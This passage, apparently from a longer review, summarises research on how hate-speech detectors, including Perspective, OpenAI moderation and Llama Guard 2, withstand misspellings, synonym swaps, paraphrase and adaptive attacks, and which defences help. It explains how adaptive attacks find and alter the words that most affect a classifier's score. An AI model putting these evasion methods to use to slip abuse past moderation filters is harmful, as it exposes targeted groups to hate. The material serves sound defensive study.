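The team tested two BERT models, one trained on about 25,000 tweets and the other on about 100,000. It also tested Perspective's "identity attack" score at a threshold of 0.5 and SiftNinja, a commercial service from Two Hat. Five years later, *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions and Its Impact on Zero-Shot* (2025) reported results for three language models on the same tests. The paper used zero-shot prompts containing different definitions of hate speech and averaged the results over the definitions.

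The table gives the percentage of hateful texts that each detector recognised. The first column of scores covers 140 explicit expressions of hatred in normal spelling.

| Detector | Tested | Normal spelling | Swapped letters | Missing letters | Missing spaces | Added spaces | Leetspeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 25,000 tweets | 2020 | 88.6 | 69.9 | 59.3 | 68.1 | 43.9 | 48.0 |
| BERT, 100,000 tweets | 2020 | 90.7 | 58.6 | 47.9 | 51.1 | 37.6 | 43.9 |
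| Perspective | December 2020 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 74.3 | 80.1 | 74.0 | 68.2 |
| SiftNinja | January 2021 | 7.9 | 11.3 | 0.0 | 13.5 | 22.5 | 16.2 |
| Llama-3, zero-shot | 2025 | ≥94 | ≥94 | ≥94 | ≥94 | 92.2 | 94.1 |
| Mistral, zero-shot | 2025 | 74.6 | ≥76 | 76.0 | 70.4 | 67.0 | 73.0 |
| Flan-T5, zero-shot | 2025 | 80.1 | ≥80 | ≥80 | ≥80 | 75.2 | 77.8 |

The 2025 figures are 100 minus the published error rates. Those marked ≥ are lower limits, inferred from the study's ranking of each model's errors.

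The older detectors recognised far fewer texts when they were written in leetspeak. Perspective recognised 98.6% of the normally spelled texts in the first column and 68.2% of the leetspeak texts, a gap of 30 points. The gaps were 41 and 47 points for the two BERT models, but at most 6 points for Llama-3 and about 2 points each for Mistral and Flan-T5.

Mistral and Flan-T5 were mediocre even on normal spelling. Mistral in 2025 recognised slightly fewer hateful texts with added spaces than Perspective did in 2020, but it also missed a quarter of the plainly worded, correctly spelled hateful texts. Most of its failures on altered text therefore look like general weakness at the task. Llama-3 did well on both normal and altered spelling.

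The normally spelled group is only a rough baseline, because the spelling tests also include other kinds of hate speech, such as threats. For the four detectors tested in 2020 and early 2021, we can use a broader baseline, the combined results for all 1,803 hateful texts in normal spelling. Perspective recognised 95% of those and 76% of the 760 altered texts, a retention ratio of 80%. The BERT models had ratios of 68% and 64%. SiftNinja had the highest ratio, 185%, but was almost useless as a detector, recognising 7% of the normally spelled texts and 13% of the altered ones.

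The two BERT models have the same architecture, but one recognised 57% of the altered texts and the other 47%, so training data alone can make a difference of ten percentage points. Llama-3 differs from both in size, architecture, training data and the way it received the task, so its lead doesn't show which of these matters most.

HateCheck has also been freely available online since its publication. Llama-3's training data may have included the test texts or discussions of them, so the model could have recognised the texts themselves as well as the disguised words. As with Perspective's retests, ruling this out would require new texts.

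### Is Llama-3 just flagging more?

All 760 altered texts are hateful, so, as in the German tests, a detector could score well by flagging too much. HateCheck contains no altered harmless texts, so the table gives the percentage of its normally spelled harmless texts that each detector wrongly labelled hateful, as a measure of how readily it flags text in general.

| Harmless texts | BERT, 25,000 tweets | BERT, 100,000 tweets | Perspective | Llama-3 | Mistral |
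|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral statements about groups | 79.4 | 41.3 | 15.9 | 8.0 | ≤24 |
| Positive statements about groups | 78.3 | 47.1 | 46.0 | 14.7 | ≤24 |
| Negated hate | 87.2 | 88.0 | 96.2 | 37.0 | ≤24 |
| Abuse of individuals | 72.3 | 44.6 | 15.4 | 62.1 | 33.6 |
| Condemnation that quotes hate | 73.4 | 67.1 | 84.4 | 93.8 | 76.6 |

Llama-3 made fewer mistakes than the BERT models and Perspective on neutral and positive statements, and far fewer on negated hate, such as a statement that no member of a group deserves to die. It was therefore not simply flagging every mention of a minority, which makes its high scores on the spelling tests more convincing than those of the German GELECTRA version that flagged nearly every one.

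But Llama-3 flagged almost every text that quoted hate speech in order to condemn it. It also flagged 62% of abuse aimed at individuals, such as "You make me sick", which HateCheck does not define as hate speech. The model seems to react strongly to hostile wording wherever it occurs, which would help it on the spelling tests, because most of each text stays readable and hostile. Mistral flagged fewer texts of both kinds, but it also missed more of the altered hate speech. Altering the spelling of HateCheck's non-hateful texts as well would help show how much of Llama-3's advantage comes from reading disguised words and how much comes from flagging hostile text generally.

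Röttger and colleagues warn against reading too much into a good result. Passing a test rules out one particular weakness but doesn't show that a model is strong in general, and a fixed set of texts becomes outdated as people change how they write.

### When the attacker can watch the score

HateCheck tests every detector with the same alterations. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used attacks that adjust to the detector. Its targets were two commercial services, Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service, and TweetHate, a RoBERTa model trained on tweets. RoBERTa is a 2019 transformer that closely resembles BERT.

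The researchers had six language models write about 34 groups of people, then labelled the texts by hand as hateful (3,641) or harmless (4,197). They chose 120 hateful texts that all three detectors had flagged. Their character-level program found the words that most affected a detector's score, then misspelled them one by one until the detector stopped flagging the text or the program ran out of options. Other programs replaced words with synonyms, mixed synonyms with misspellings, or paraphrased the whole text.

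The table gives macro-averaged F1 on all the unaltered texts, followed by the attack success rates. It includes only the more successful of the two synonym attacks.

| Detector | F1, unaltered | Misspellings | Misspellings and synonyms | Synonyms | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.821 | 78.2% | 84.9% | 96.6% | 82.4% |
| OpenAI text-moderation | 0.852 | 72.8% | 83.3% | 97.4% | 93.9% |
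| TweetHate | 0.864 | 75.8% | 78.3% | 97.5% | 83.3% |

Misspelling about one word in eight got roughly three-quarters of the texts past each detector. The three success rates are within 6 points of one another, which is too close to rank the detectors. With 120 texts and a success rate of 75%, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points either way.

The attack needed between 82 and 126 queries per text on average, so it assumes that the attacker can see the detector's score and try many times. Someone posting on an ordinary website usually learns only whether a comment stayed up. The test is therefore harder on the detectors than the attacks most users could carry out.

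All three detectors were more vulnerable to synonyms than to misspellings. A detector that learned to undo every misspelling would still have missed nearly all of these texts once the program replaced the right words with synonyms. The misspelled versions also scored lower than the synonym versions on an automatic measure of how close their meaning was to the originals, though people can often understand typos that lower this score.

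As in the Perspective retests, the attack's success rate depends on the threshold. The attack counted as successful only when it lowered Perspective's score below 0.356, so it would have succeeded more often against a website that flags only scores of 0.7 or more.

### A repeat in 2026

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) reran these attacks in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, using the original 120 texts and the programs that Shen and colleagues had released. This is one of the few times a second team has repeated an attack on a commercial detector with the same texts and software.

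Most success rates against Perspective and TweetHate were within one percentage point of the originals. For TweetHate, this only confirms that the rerun worked, because the model is downloadable and doesn't change. Perspective could have changed between the two studies, and both Google and OpenAI had acknowledged the original findings when Shen and colleagues reported them. Yet Perspective remained about as easy to fool as before. Its F1 score on unaltered texts also hardly changed, at 0.819 compared with 0.821. Google may not have updated the model in the meantime.

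OpenAI had retired text-moderation, so Becker and colleagues attacked its successor, omni-moderation (version dated 26 September 2024). They conclude that it resists the attacks slightly better than the old model did. The attacks included synonyms and paraphrases as well as misspellings, so this conclusion is not specific to spelling. On unaltered texts, both models had an F1 of 0.838.

A slight improvement is hard to establish with this method. When Becker and colleagues drew a new random sample of 120 texts from the same collection, the attacks succeeded 6.2 percentage points less often on average, a difference unlikely to be due to chance alone. The ranking of the attacks stayed almost the same. A detector could appear 6 points more robust in a later study only because the researchers picked different texts.

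Becker and colleagues suspect that the original sample was unusually easy to attack. Shen and colleagues selected texts using a lower threshold for OpenAI's detector than they used during the attack, and at the higher threshold the detector missed six of the 120 unaltered texts. Counting those six as successes would inflate the results, but Shen and colleagues seem to have left them out, because the published rates for that detector match whole numbers of texts out of 114 and not out of 120 (72.8% is 83 of 114). Texts that scored just above the higher threshold could still have made the attack look stronger than it was.

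Becker and colleagues took a third sample from a new collection they built with nine language models, three of them newer than those in the original study. Success rates on this sample differed from the original rates by 4 to 5 points on average, some higher and some lower. A large share of the attacks still worked, so the weakness is not limited to texts from one set of models. But all three samples consist of machine-written text, and detectors do worse on hate speech written by people, even when it is unaltered. In the original study, Perspective's F1 was 0.679 on comments from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube.

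### Five services without an attack

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), the largest audit of commercial services, contains some indirect evidence about altered spelling, though it did not test it. The audit mainly examined whether services treat different groups of people equally. Between March and August 2024, the researchers sent about five million queries to five services. In one experiment, they replaced words for a minority with words for a majority and compared the scores.

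They also took a random 5% of the errors on two datasets and worked out by hand why the services had made them. The next table gives the share of missed hateful texts in this sample that they attributed to spelling variations, along with each service's AUC on two collections of unaltered text, Civil Comments and ToxiGen. Unlike Civil Comments, ToxiGen contains mostly subtle, machine-written statements about minorities.

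| Service | AUC, Civil Comments | AUC, ToxiGen | Misses examined | Due to spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 0.974 | 0.792 | 226 | 0% |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.869 | 0.872 | 312 | 2% |
| Google Natural Language | 0.674 | 0.650 | 220 | 0% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 0.817 | 0.670 | 181 | 3% |
| Perspective | 0.972 | 0.829 | 147 | 2% |

In total, altered spelling accounted for about 15 of the 1,086 misses, while indirectly expressed hate accounted for around a fifth or more of each service's misses. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that spelling variations seem to cause fewer difficulties for these services.

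The percentages could be just as low if the services had no resistance to altered spelling. Suppose 10 of 1,000 hateful texts contain a disguised word and a service misses all 10. If it also misses 40% of the other 990, or 396 texts, spelling accounts for only 2.5% of its misses. To judge how well a service detects disguised words, we would also need to know how many such texts it caught, but the audit reports only those it missed. The result does suggest that indirect wording is a much bigger problem than spelling in ordinary datasets, where few people are trying to evade a filter.

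### An attack on Llama Guard 2

In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) attacked BERT, RoBERTa and Llama Guard 2. Llama Guard 2 has 8 billion parameters, more than sixty times as many as either of the others. They trained BERT and RoBERTa separately on Jigsaw's collection of online comments and on ToxiGen, producing four classifiers, and used Llama Guard 2 as Meta released it.

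Their attack replaces whole tokens and doesn't misspell anything. It uses the model's internal calculations to work out which changes would increase the model's error the most, then picks real tokens close to those changes. In one example, "Your observations are consistent with those of most imbeciles" becomes "your terms are consistent with those of most imbeciles", and the classifier no longer labels the sentence toxic, even though the insult is intact and correctly spelled. The results therefore provide little evidence about altered spelling, but they are still relevant because they compare a detector built on a large language model with older ones under a similar adaptive attack.

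| Classifier and texts | Accuracy before attack | Share of texts attacked successfully | Accuracy on those texts | Same, with one attention head off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 78.4% | 67.9% | 0.1% | 50.5% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 79.9% | 32.6% | 0.2% | 70.6% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.4% | 69.1% | 0.2% | 23.8% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.0% | 60.8% | 0.1% | 23.6% |
| Llama Guard 2, ToxiGen | 69.2% | 80.5% | 3.3% | 40.6% |

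The attack's success rates are more informative than the models' accuracy, which Furniturewala and Zubiaga measured only on texts for which the attack had worked. That accuracy was therefore bound to be close to zero, as they report for every model. Against RoBERTa on Jigsaw comments, the attack failed on two-thirds of the texts.

Llama Guard 2 had the highest attack success rate, at 80.5% of 2,000 texts. Its size evidently did not protect it from an attacker with access to its internals. It was also the least accurate classifier before the attack, and small edits may be enough to change the output of a model that often has low confidence. The attack on RoBERTa used BERT to suggest replacements, which may have made RoBERTa look more robust than it is.

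Furniturewala and Zubiaga also gave Llama Guard 2 the texts that had fooled the older models. Texts designed for the two Jigsaw classifiers misled it in only 2% to 3% of cases, and those designed for the two ToxiGen classifiers in 8% to 15%. A new attack designed for Llama Guard 2 worked on four texts in five, so testing it only with the old attacks could have made it look very robust. The overall figures for the old attacks cover both harmless and toxic texts. Among toxic ToxiGen texts alone, the old alterations misled it in 31% to 42% of cases.

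### What switching off an attention head repairs

The last column of the table shows the study's best-known result, the gain in accuracy from switching off a single attention head. An attention head is a small component of a transformer that determines how much each token draws on the others. BERT and RoBERTa have 144 heads each, and Llama Guard 2 has 1,024. Furniturewala and Zubiaga set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured the model's accuracy on the successfully attacked texts. Switching off a single head raised RoBERTa's accuracy on Jigsaw by 70.4 points. For Llama Guard 2, the largest gain from switching off one head was 37.3 points.

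They report that switching off as many as two heads lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on unaltered Jigsaw text by no more than 0.6 points, but only 7.9% of the comments in that test set were toxic. On a set with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, switching off just one head lowered accuracy by 11.6 points.

The reason is clear from another experiment, in which they varied the share of toxic texts. With two heads switched off, RoBERTa's results on Jigsaw comments were as follows.

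| Share of toxic texts | Accuracy gained on attacked texts | Accuracy lost on unaltered texts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.1 points | 1.7 points |
| 50% | 48.6 points | 19.5 points |
| 90% | 9.9 points | 36.9 points |

Accuracy on a mixed set is a weighted average of the accuracy on harmless texts and on toxic ones. If *h* is the gain on attacked harmless texts and *t* the gain on attacked toxic ones, the first and last rows give two equations:

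0.9*h* + 0.1*t* = 87.1
0.1*h* + 0.9*t* = 9.9

The solution is *h* ≈ 97 and *t* ≈ 0. The repair corrected RoBERTa's classification of nearly all the harmless comments that the attack had caused it to flag, but of almost none of the toxic comments that the attack had hidden. The same calculation for unaltered texts gives a loss of about 41 points on toxic comments and a gain of about 3 on harmless ones. The two heads therefore contribute much of the model's ability to detect toxicity, and without them it flags far fewer comments of any kind.

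This also explains why the headline figures were so good. The set of 7,400 texts contained only 583 toxic ones, so at least 88% of the successful attacks on BERT's Jigsaw classifier, and at least 75% of those on RoBERTa's, involved harmless comments. Switching off these heads would make the problem worse for a website whose users are trying to hide abuse.

On ToxiGen, where the attacked texts were more evenly balanced, the repair did help the models detect some disguised abuse. The same calculation gives a gain of about 40 points on attacked toxic texts for RoBERTa and 13 for BERT. But training the models on attacked examples worked better, raising accuracy on attacked texts to 59% for RoBERTa and 45% for BERT, compared with 30% and 29% when the researchers switched off two heads.

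There is no such breakdown for Llama Guard 2, and Furniturewala and Zubiaga did not measure how the repair affects its accuracy on unaltered text. The repair might reduce that accuracy less than it did for RoBERTa, because Llama Guard 2's most vulnerable heads were mostly in the first two of its 32 layers, while the heads it relied on most for unaltered text were in layers 7 to 14.

### Newer models as judges

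The newest language model that classified hate speech in any of these experiments is GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI released in 2025. Becker and colleagues used it to label their new collection because they could not label 16,524 texts by hand. They checked its labels against the human ones in the original HateBench collection, where its F1 for hate speech was 0.865, about level with TweetHate, the best of the original detectors. It found 92% of the hateful texts but labelled 748 harmless texts as hateful, more than twice the number of hateful texts it labelled harmless.

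GPT-5-mini was not one of the three attack targets, so these scores apply only to normal spelling. They make it a reasonable candidate for a test on altered text.

General-purpose models also don't always give a usable answer. In a check on 900 texts from the new collection, GPT-5-mini failed to give one of the three permitted labels 124 times. The researchers labelled those texts themselves and found that 70 were hateful. An automatic filter would need a rule for texts the model didn't label. Letting them through could miss a lot of abuse even if the model had recognised every word, while blocking them would raise the filter's recall for reasons unrelated to how well the model understood them.

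Models can fail to give usable predictions much more often in other languages. *SGHateCheck* (2024) adapts HateCheck to Singlish, Malay, Mandarin and Tamil. One model it tested, SEA-LION, gave no usable prediction for 1,979 Tamil texts and 1,693 Mandarin texts after training on English data. After training on several languages, the number for Tamil fell to one.

The spelling tests also have to change with the writing system. Röttger and colleagues wrote separate ones for Arabic and Mandarin when they extended HateCheck to ten languages, and *SGHateCheck* has 55 Mandarin texts that use pinyin, the spelling of Chinese words in Latin letters. A model's score on English leetspeak is weak evidence of how it would do on these tests.

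## Do defences against known alterations hold against new ones?

A detector can do better on altered spelling because it has become harder to fool in general, or because it has learned particular tricks. Published examples cannot show which, so testing this requires alterations that the developers did not prepare for. *NoisyHate* reports that by 2022 Perspective gave two of the altered sentences from 2017 scores of 0.88 and 0.86. However, the "love" attack still kept all nine English sentences below 0.7.

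### Repairing the detectors of 2018

After attacking their seven detectors, Gröndahl and colleagues tried to protect them. For adversarial training, they ran a copy of every training text through the attack program and retrained the detector on both versions. They altered harmless texts as well as hateful ones, so a detector could not learn that odd spelling means hate.

The table gives hate-class F1 under attack, before and after this training, for four of the seven detectors.

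| Alteration | CNN+GRU, T2 | LSTM, T2 | CNN+GRU, T3 | Logistic regression, characters, W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original detector) | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Leetspeak | 0.09 → 0.77 | 0.19 → 0.71 | 0.03 → 0.76 | 0.61 → 0.74 |
| Typos | 0.27 → 0.67 | 0.40 → 0.66 | 0.23 → 0.61 | 0.60 → 0.71 |
| Spaces inserted | 0.43 → 0.66 | 0.42 → 0.64 | 0.08 → 0.63 | 0.75 → 0.71 |
| Spaces removed | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.02 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.54 → 0.75 |
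| Common words added | 0.64 → 0.75 | 0.27 → 0.68 | 0.18 → 0.70 | 0.48 → 0.68 |

Leetspeak was the easiest alteration to learn, because each word had only one disguised form. Gröndahl and colleagues point out that a filter could also turn the digits back into letters, though it would have to leave real numbers unchanged.

Typos and inserted spaces are random, so a word has several disguised forms. With the first and last letters fixed, a word of *n* letters has (*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)/2 possible swaps of two letters, which is 3 for "idiot" and 28 for a ten-letter word. A single space can be inserted in only 4 places in "idiot" and 9 in a ten-letter word.

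Gröndahl and colleagues expected training to help little against inserted spaces, because the number of ways to split a whole comment grows so quickly with its length. Training helped more than they expected, leaving the five word models 0.06 to 0.10 below their original scores. This is probably because a word model can recognise individual fragments from training even if the whole comment was never split in the same way. The four ways of splitting "idiot" produce only eight fragments, and most fragments of a common insult will appear somewhere in the training data.

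Training on altered comments does little to help a word model when all the spaces are removed, because having seen "youareanidiot" helps only if someone posts exactly that comment again. The character models recovered fully because the letter sequences in the insult are still there.

Gröndahl and colleagues found a simpler way to repair the character models by deleting all spaces from the training and test texts. "Idiot" and "id iot" then become the same input. The defence works even against placements of spaces that no attacker has tried yet, because it discards the information that the attacker manipulates. F1 fell by at most 0.03. However, the defence covers only spaces, and a word model can't use it.

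They also put a spell checker in front of the detectors. For CNN+GRU on T2, it raised the score under typos from 0.27 to 0.68, slightly better than adversarial training. On T3, the score rose only from 0.23 to 0.43. The checker may have changed some typos to the wrong word, or to a word missing from T3's small vocabulary.

Defences can also lower a model's score. Training on inserted spaces lowered the character model's score from 0.75 to 0.71, although inserted spaces had never been a problem for it. For logistic regression on T1, training on texts with added non-hateful words lowered the score under that attack from 0.45 to 0.30.

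The harmless test texts kept their normal spelling, so extra false alarms on ordinary comments would have lowered the F1 scores in the table. With a score of 0.77, there could not have been many. The test did not measure false alarms on badly typed harmless comments.

All these results also come from testing a retrained detector on the same alteration it was trained on. Training on leetspeak and testing on typos would have shown whether the detector had learned anything more general. The same limit applies to the results of Lees and colleagues at Google, who trained a subword model further and brought its score on comments altered by a single program close to its original score.

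### What people type and what programs type

A developer who trains on machine-made alterations also needs them to resemble the ones people use. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) checked this for three published attack programs. TextBugger imitates typing errors, DeepWordBug uses lookalike characters, and VIPER uses accented letters. The team generated every variant each program could make of five common offensive words, then counted the variants that at least 50 different people had used on Reddit.

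TextBugger did best, with 126 of its 244 variants found in real use, compared with 1 of 31 for VIPER and none of 31 for DeepWordBug. But when TextBugger was given a list of more than 3,000 offensive words, only 7% of its variants appeared in 34 million comments on news articles. If a detector is trained on these programs' output, many of its training examples therefore contain spellings that hardly anyone uses.

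People alter words in ways the programs don't, such as stretching them, adding hyphens, swapping in letters that sound the same, or capitalising part of a word to bring out a second meaning, as in "democRATs". Le and colleagues collected more than 600,000 such variants from 18 million real sentences by looking for words that sound alike and differ by only a few characters. They call both this method and the attack they built on it ANTHRO.

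They then showed people pairs of successfully disguised comments, one from ANTHRO and one from TextBugger. Participants more often judged the ANTHRO version closer to the original meaning and more likely to have been written by a person. TextBugger sometimes destroys the insult it is supposed to hide, for example by turning "dumb" into "dub", so a detector that misses such a comment has not necessarily failed.

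Misspellings written by people are not always readable either. *NoisyHate* took online comments, used a program to find the word that most affected a toxicity classifier, and replaced it with a misspelling that ANTHRO had found on social media. Paid workers saw 2,120 of these sentences next to the clean versions. *NoisyHate* discarded 413 because workers had not correctly located the altered word. Workers approved 1,339 of the remaining 1,707, or 78%, but rejected more than 30% of the misspellings that dropped letters or used special characters. Ordinary readers, who would not see the original sentence, would probably have struggled with more of the misspellings.

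### Turning the text back

Many websites could clean up a comment before classifying it. Normalisation replaces accented and lookalike characters with plain letters, while spelling correction tries to restore the intended word. Le and colleagues tested both, using the neural spelling corrector NeuSpell, on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained to detect toxic comments, hate speech or cyberbullying. The table shows attack success rates against RoBERTa, averaged over the three tasks.

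| Attack | No defence | Normalisation | Normalisation and NeuSpell |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER (accents) | 100% | 12% | 11% |
| DeepWordBug (lookalikes) | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| TextBugger (typos) | 79% | 81% | 64% |
| ANTHRO (human spellings) | 85% | 87% | 84% |

Normalisation nearly eliminated the two attacks that follow a fixed character table, because a defender can apply the table in reverse. NeuSpell helped against TextBugger, probably because it was trained on similar artificial typos. Against the human spellings used by ANTHRO, it barely helped RoBERTa but reduced the attack's success rate on BERT from 75% to 63%.

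Part of the difference between the two models comes from capital letters. The version of BERT in this test converts everything to lower case, so "democRATs" becomes "democrats", whereas RoBERTa treats them as different strings. Discarding capitalisation, like deleting spaces, blocked one kind of attack completely, but it also makes "US" and "us" the same word. Similarly, a filter that collapsed doubled letters to undo stretched words would turn "good" into "god".

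*NoisyHate* measured how often four spelling correctors restored the intended word in its 1,339 sentences.

| Corrector | Repeated letters | Dropped letters | Special characters | Mixed capitals | All types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 70% | 75% | 32% | 93% | 76% |
| pyspellchecker | 54% | 48% | 81% | 95% | 73% |
| Bing | 41% | 53% | 43% | 94% | 63% |
| NeuSpell | 29% | 55% | 45% | 87% | 58% |

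All the spelling correctors handled capitals easily, but none was best at everything. Repeated letters are hard to correct because correctors usually search for dictionary words within a few changes of the misspelling, and every extra letter adds a change.

These percentages don't measure the errors that correctors introduce. A corrector can turn a surname, a dialect word or a foreign word into an insult that the commenter never wrote. *NoisyHate* removed sentences with non-standard English words before making its alterations, so the correctors were tested on few such words. Before using a corrector, a website would need to compare the false positive rate on its own harmless comments with and without it.

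### When the attacker can try again

NeuSpell restored 58% of the human misspellings in *NoisyHate* but did little to stop ANTHRO, because ANTHRO is an adaptive attack. It tries one spelling after another on the defended model and needs only one that works. If a corrector fixes each spelling with a probability of 58%, independently of the others, it has a 0.58^5, or about 7%, chance of fixing all of five candidates. In the other 93% of cases, at least one misspelling reaches the classifier, though the classifier may still label the text correctly.

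*CRYPTEXT* (2023), which describes a database of human misspellings, defines any altered text as a perturbation, but as adversarial only if the alteration changes a model's label. Testing a detector on a fixed list of perturbations measures how well it handles the spellings likely to appear in use, while an adaptive attack tests whether a determined person can find a spelling that changes its label.

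The two can give very different answers about the same detector. Le and colleagues took 200 toxic comments and replaced words at random with human misspellings. Perspective flagged 95% of the originals and still flagged 82% when the program had altered half of each comment. When the attack could choose its spellings, drawing on both ANTHRO and TextBugger, the figure fell to 12%. (The paper calls these figures precision, but since all 200 comments were toxic, they must be recall.)

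Le and colleagues also tested two defences against human misspellings, then added a kind of alteration the defences did not cover. One defence was a classifier that receives a code for each word's sound instead of its spelling, so "idiot" and "idiiot" get the same code. The other was adversarial training, in which they trained BERT on human misspellings from a separate collection of news comments. The table gives attack success rates on two of the three tasks, for ANTHRO alone and for ANTHRO combined with TextBugger's typos.

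| Defence | ANTHRO, toxic comments | ANTHRO, cyberbullying | Combined, toxic comments | Combined, cyberbullying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (BERT) | 72% | 71% | 82% | 88% |
| Normalisation and NeuSpell | 65% | 60% | 85% | 84% |
| Adversarial training | 41% | 35% | 72% | 67% |
| Sound codes | 14% | 15% | 86% | 92% |

Sound codes protected the classifier almost completely against the alterations in the first two columns, but not against typos, which often change how a word sounds. Once the attacker could use typos, this classifier was slightly easier to fool than BERT without any defence.

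Adversarial training worked better, lowering the combined attack's success rate by 10 percentage points on toxic comments and 21 on cyberbullying. Some of what the model learned from human misspellings may have helped it handle typos, but the improvement may also come partly from blocking the human misspellings included in the attack. The attack still succeeded on at least two-thirds of the texts.

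Similarly, in 2025 Llama Guard 2 resisted most texts designed to fool older classifiers, but not an attack designed to fool it.

### People attack, researchers retrain

Researchers can also hire people to attack a detector instead of writing a program to do it. The attackers type texts into a website, immediately see how the model labels them, and try to get hate past the model or get harmless texts flagged. After each round, the researchers add the texts to the training data, retrain the model and start again. The fooling rate is the share of texts that the model mislabels.

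*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) ran four rounds in English against RoBERTa with 20 trained people. *Hatemoji* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) continued from there with three rounds in which every text had to contain an emoji. Goldzycher and colleagues, whose results on HateCheck's spelling tests appeared earlier, ran the third project in German and numbered their rounds separately, from 1 to 4.

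| Project | Round | Texts | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vidgen and colleagues | 1 | 11,157 | 54.7% |
| | 2 | 9,996 | 34.3% |
| | 3 | 9,950 | 27.8% |
| | 4 | 10,152 | 27.7% |
| Kirk and colleagues | 5 | 1,994 | about 63% |
| | 6 | 1,966 | about 39% |
| | 7 | 1,952 | about 38% |
| Goldzycher and colleagues | 1 | 2,175 | 41.3% |
| | 2 | 4,134 | 34.5% of newly written texts |
| | 3 | 3,227 | none (see below) |
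| | 4 | 1,460 | 37.8% of edited texts, 31.3% of newly written ones |

The emoji rates are approximate because Kirk and colleagues give the changes between rounds. In the German project, people wrote freely only in the first round. In the second they mainly checked translations of the English texts by Vidgen and colleagues, and in the third, newspaper sentences that the model had flagged. Nearly all of those texts had fooled the model because the team chose them for that, so a fooling rate would be meaningless. In the fourth round people edited earlier texts to reverse their correct label. The rates for newly written texts in rounds 2 and 4 rest on only 138 and 160 texts, too few to tell the two rounds apart.

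Altered spelling was probably a small part of these evaluations. In their second round, Vidgen and colleagues suggested ten ways of writing hate that might fool the model, three of which were misspellings, but they did not count the resulting texts. If people used the ten suggestions equally often in that round's roughly 2,500 newly written hateful texts, around 750 contained misspellings, or 2% of the full dataset. Kirk and colleagues labelled their texts by the type and target of hate, and Goldzycher and colleagues grouped theirs by topic, so neither breakdown shows how many texts relied on spelling. The fooling rates are therefore mostly evidence about how well the models handle wording.

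### Stronger models or tired attackers?

The rate at which people fooled Vidgen and colleagues' model halved over four rounds. Improvements to the model could explain this, but the rate also depends on the people trying to fool the model, who may run out of ideas. Kirk and colleagues warn that attackers who have exhausted their creativity start to write simple or unrealistic texts.

In the second English round, some people also reused one sentence pattern and changed only the group it named. This is an efficient way to exploit a weakness, but once such texts are in the training data, the model can learn the pattern and get many similar texts right. Vidgen and colleagues banned the practice. They also noticed that the model scored well on texts by people whose other texts it had trained on, but substantially worse on texts by people it had not encountered, so it had evidently learned some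 of the habits of particular writers.

The bias can also go in the other direction, because people get better at fooling models with practice, so a model could be improving even if its fooling rate stays constant. The instructions changed from round to round too, and from the third round on, people based their texts on real hateful content.

Testing all the models on the same texts removes most of these problems. None of the four English models had trained on texts from the fourth round. On that round's test set, the first and second models both had a macro-averaged F1 score of 0.61, while the third scored 0.75 and the fourth 0.76. The fooling rate fell by 20 points between the first and second models, even though they scored the same on these texts, and by only 6.5 points between the second and third, where the score rose by 0.14. The second model had apparently become familiar with the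 first round's texts without getting better at later ones. The fourth model's score may slightly understate its ability, because people wrote these texts specifically to fool it.

On HateCheck, accuracy rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the fourth. The second model's training data added the texts from the first round, about 65% of which were hateful. This model correctly classified 91% of HateCheck's hateful texts but only 67% of the harmless ones, a smaller share than the first model. The fourth model correctly classified 95% of the hateful texts and 93% of the harmless ones. However, Vidgen and colleagues caution that HateCheck was not a fully independent check, because the ten suggestions of the second round covered many of the weaknesses it tests.

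The emoji rounds were a better test of resistance to something new, and training on the four earlier rounds, which had not covered this kind of writing, gave little protection. By the end of the fourth round, people could fool the English model with only 28% of their texts. Kirk and colleagues started from a model with a newer architecture, trained on all four rounds, and people fooled it with more than 60% of their emoji texts, a higher rate than for the first model. The F1 score of the model they started from was 0.85 on texts without emojis and 0.49 on texts with them.

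The gap closed after one round with about 2,000 emoji texts, which raised the score on emoji texts to 0.77. Two more rounds brought no further gain. Developers apparently need few examples to teach a model most of what it needs to know about a trick, but they first have to find out about the trick.

Kirk and colleagues also built a test that, unlike most spelling tests in this field, includes harmless texts with disguised letters. It contains 430 hateful texts in which emojis stand for letters and 45 similar but harmless texts, such as a sentence about hating dogs. Before any emoji training, the model classified 85% of the hateful texts and 67% of the harmless ones correctly. After two rounds of emoji training, the figures were 83% and 64%. Other versions recognised up to 91% of the hateful texts, but Kirk and colleagues report that all their models continued to struggle with the harmless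 ones. The models seem to have learned to associate disguised letters with hate more than to recognise the disguised words.

### Does variety help?

If a model mostly learns to handle the kinds of attack it has seen, its training data should include as many kinds as possible. Goldzycher and colleagues tested this by adding different sets of 800 texts to the original training data of their German model. Texts from the first round, in which people wrote whatever they liked, raised its accuracy on HateCheck from 76.8% to 79.6%. The same number of texts drawn from all four rounds raised it to 86.6%. Using the whole training set, which was almost ten times as large, added only another 2.4 points.

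The earlier spelling results showed that even varied training helped unevenly. The final model became better at handling added spaces but worse at handling swapped letters, a new weakness that a single average would hide.

Goldzycher and colleagues also tried their test texts on detectors that had played no part in the rounds. The scores are macro-averaged F1.

| Detector | Score |
|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.610 |
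| German model before the rounds | 0.623 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.695 |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 0.790 |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 0.809 |
| German model after all rounds | 0.822 |
| GPT-4 with five examples | 0.833 |

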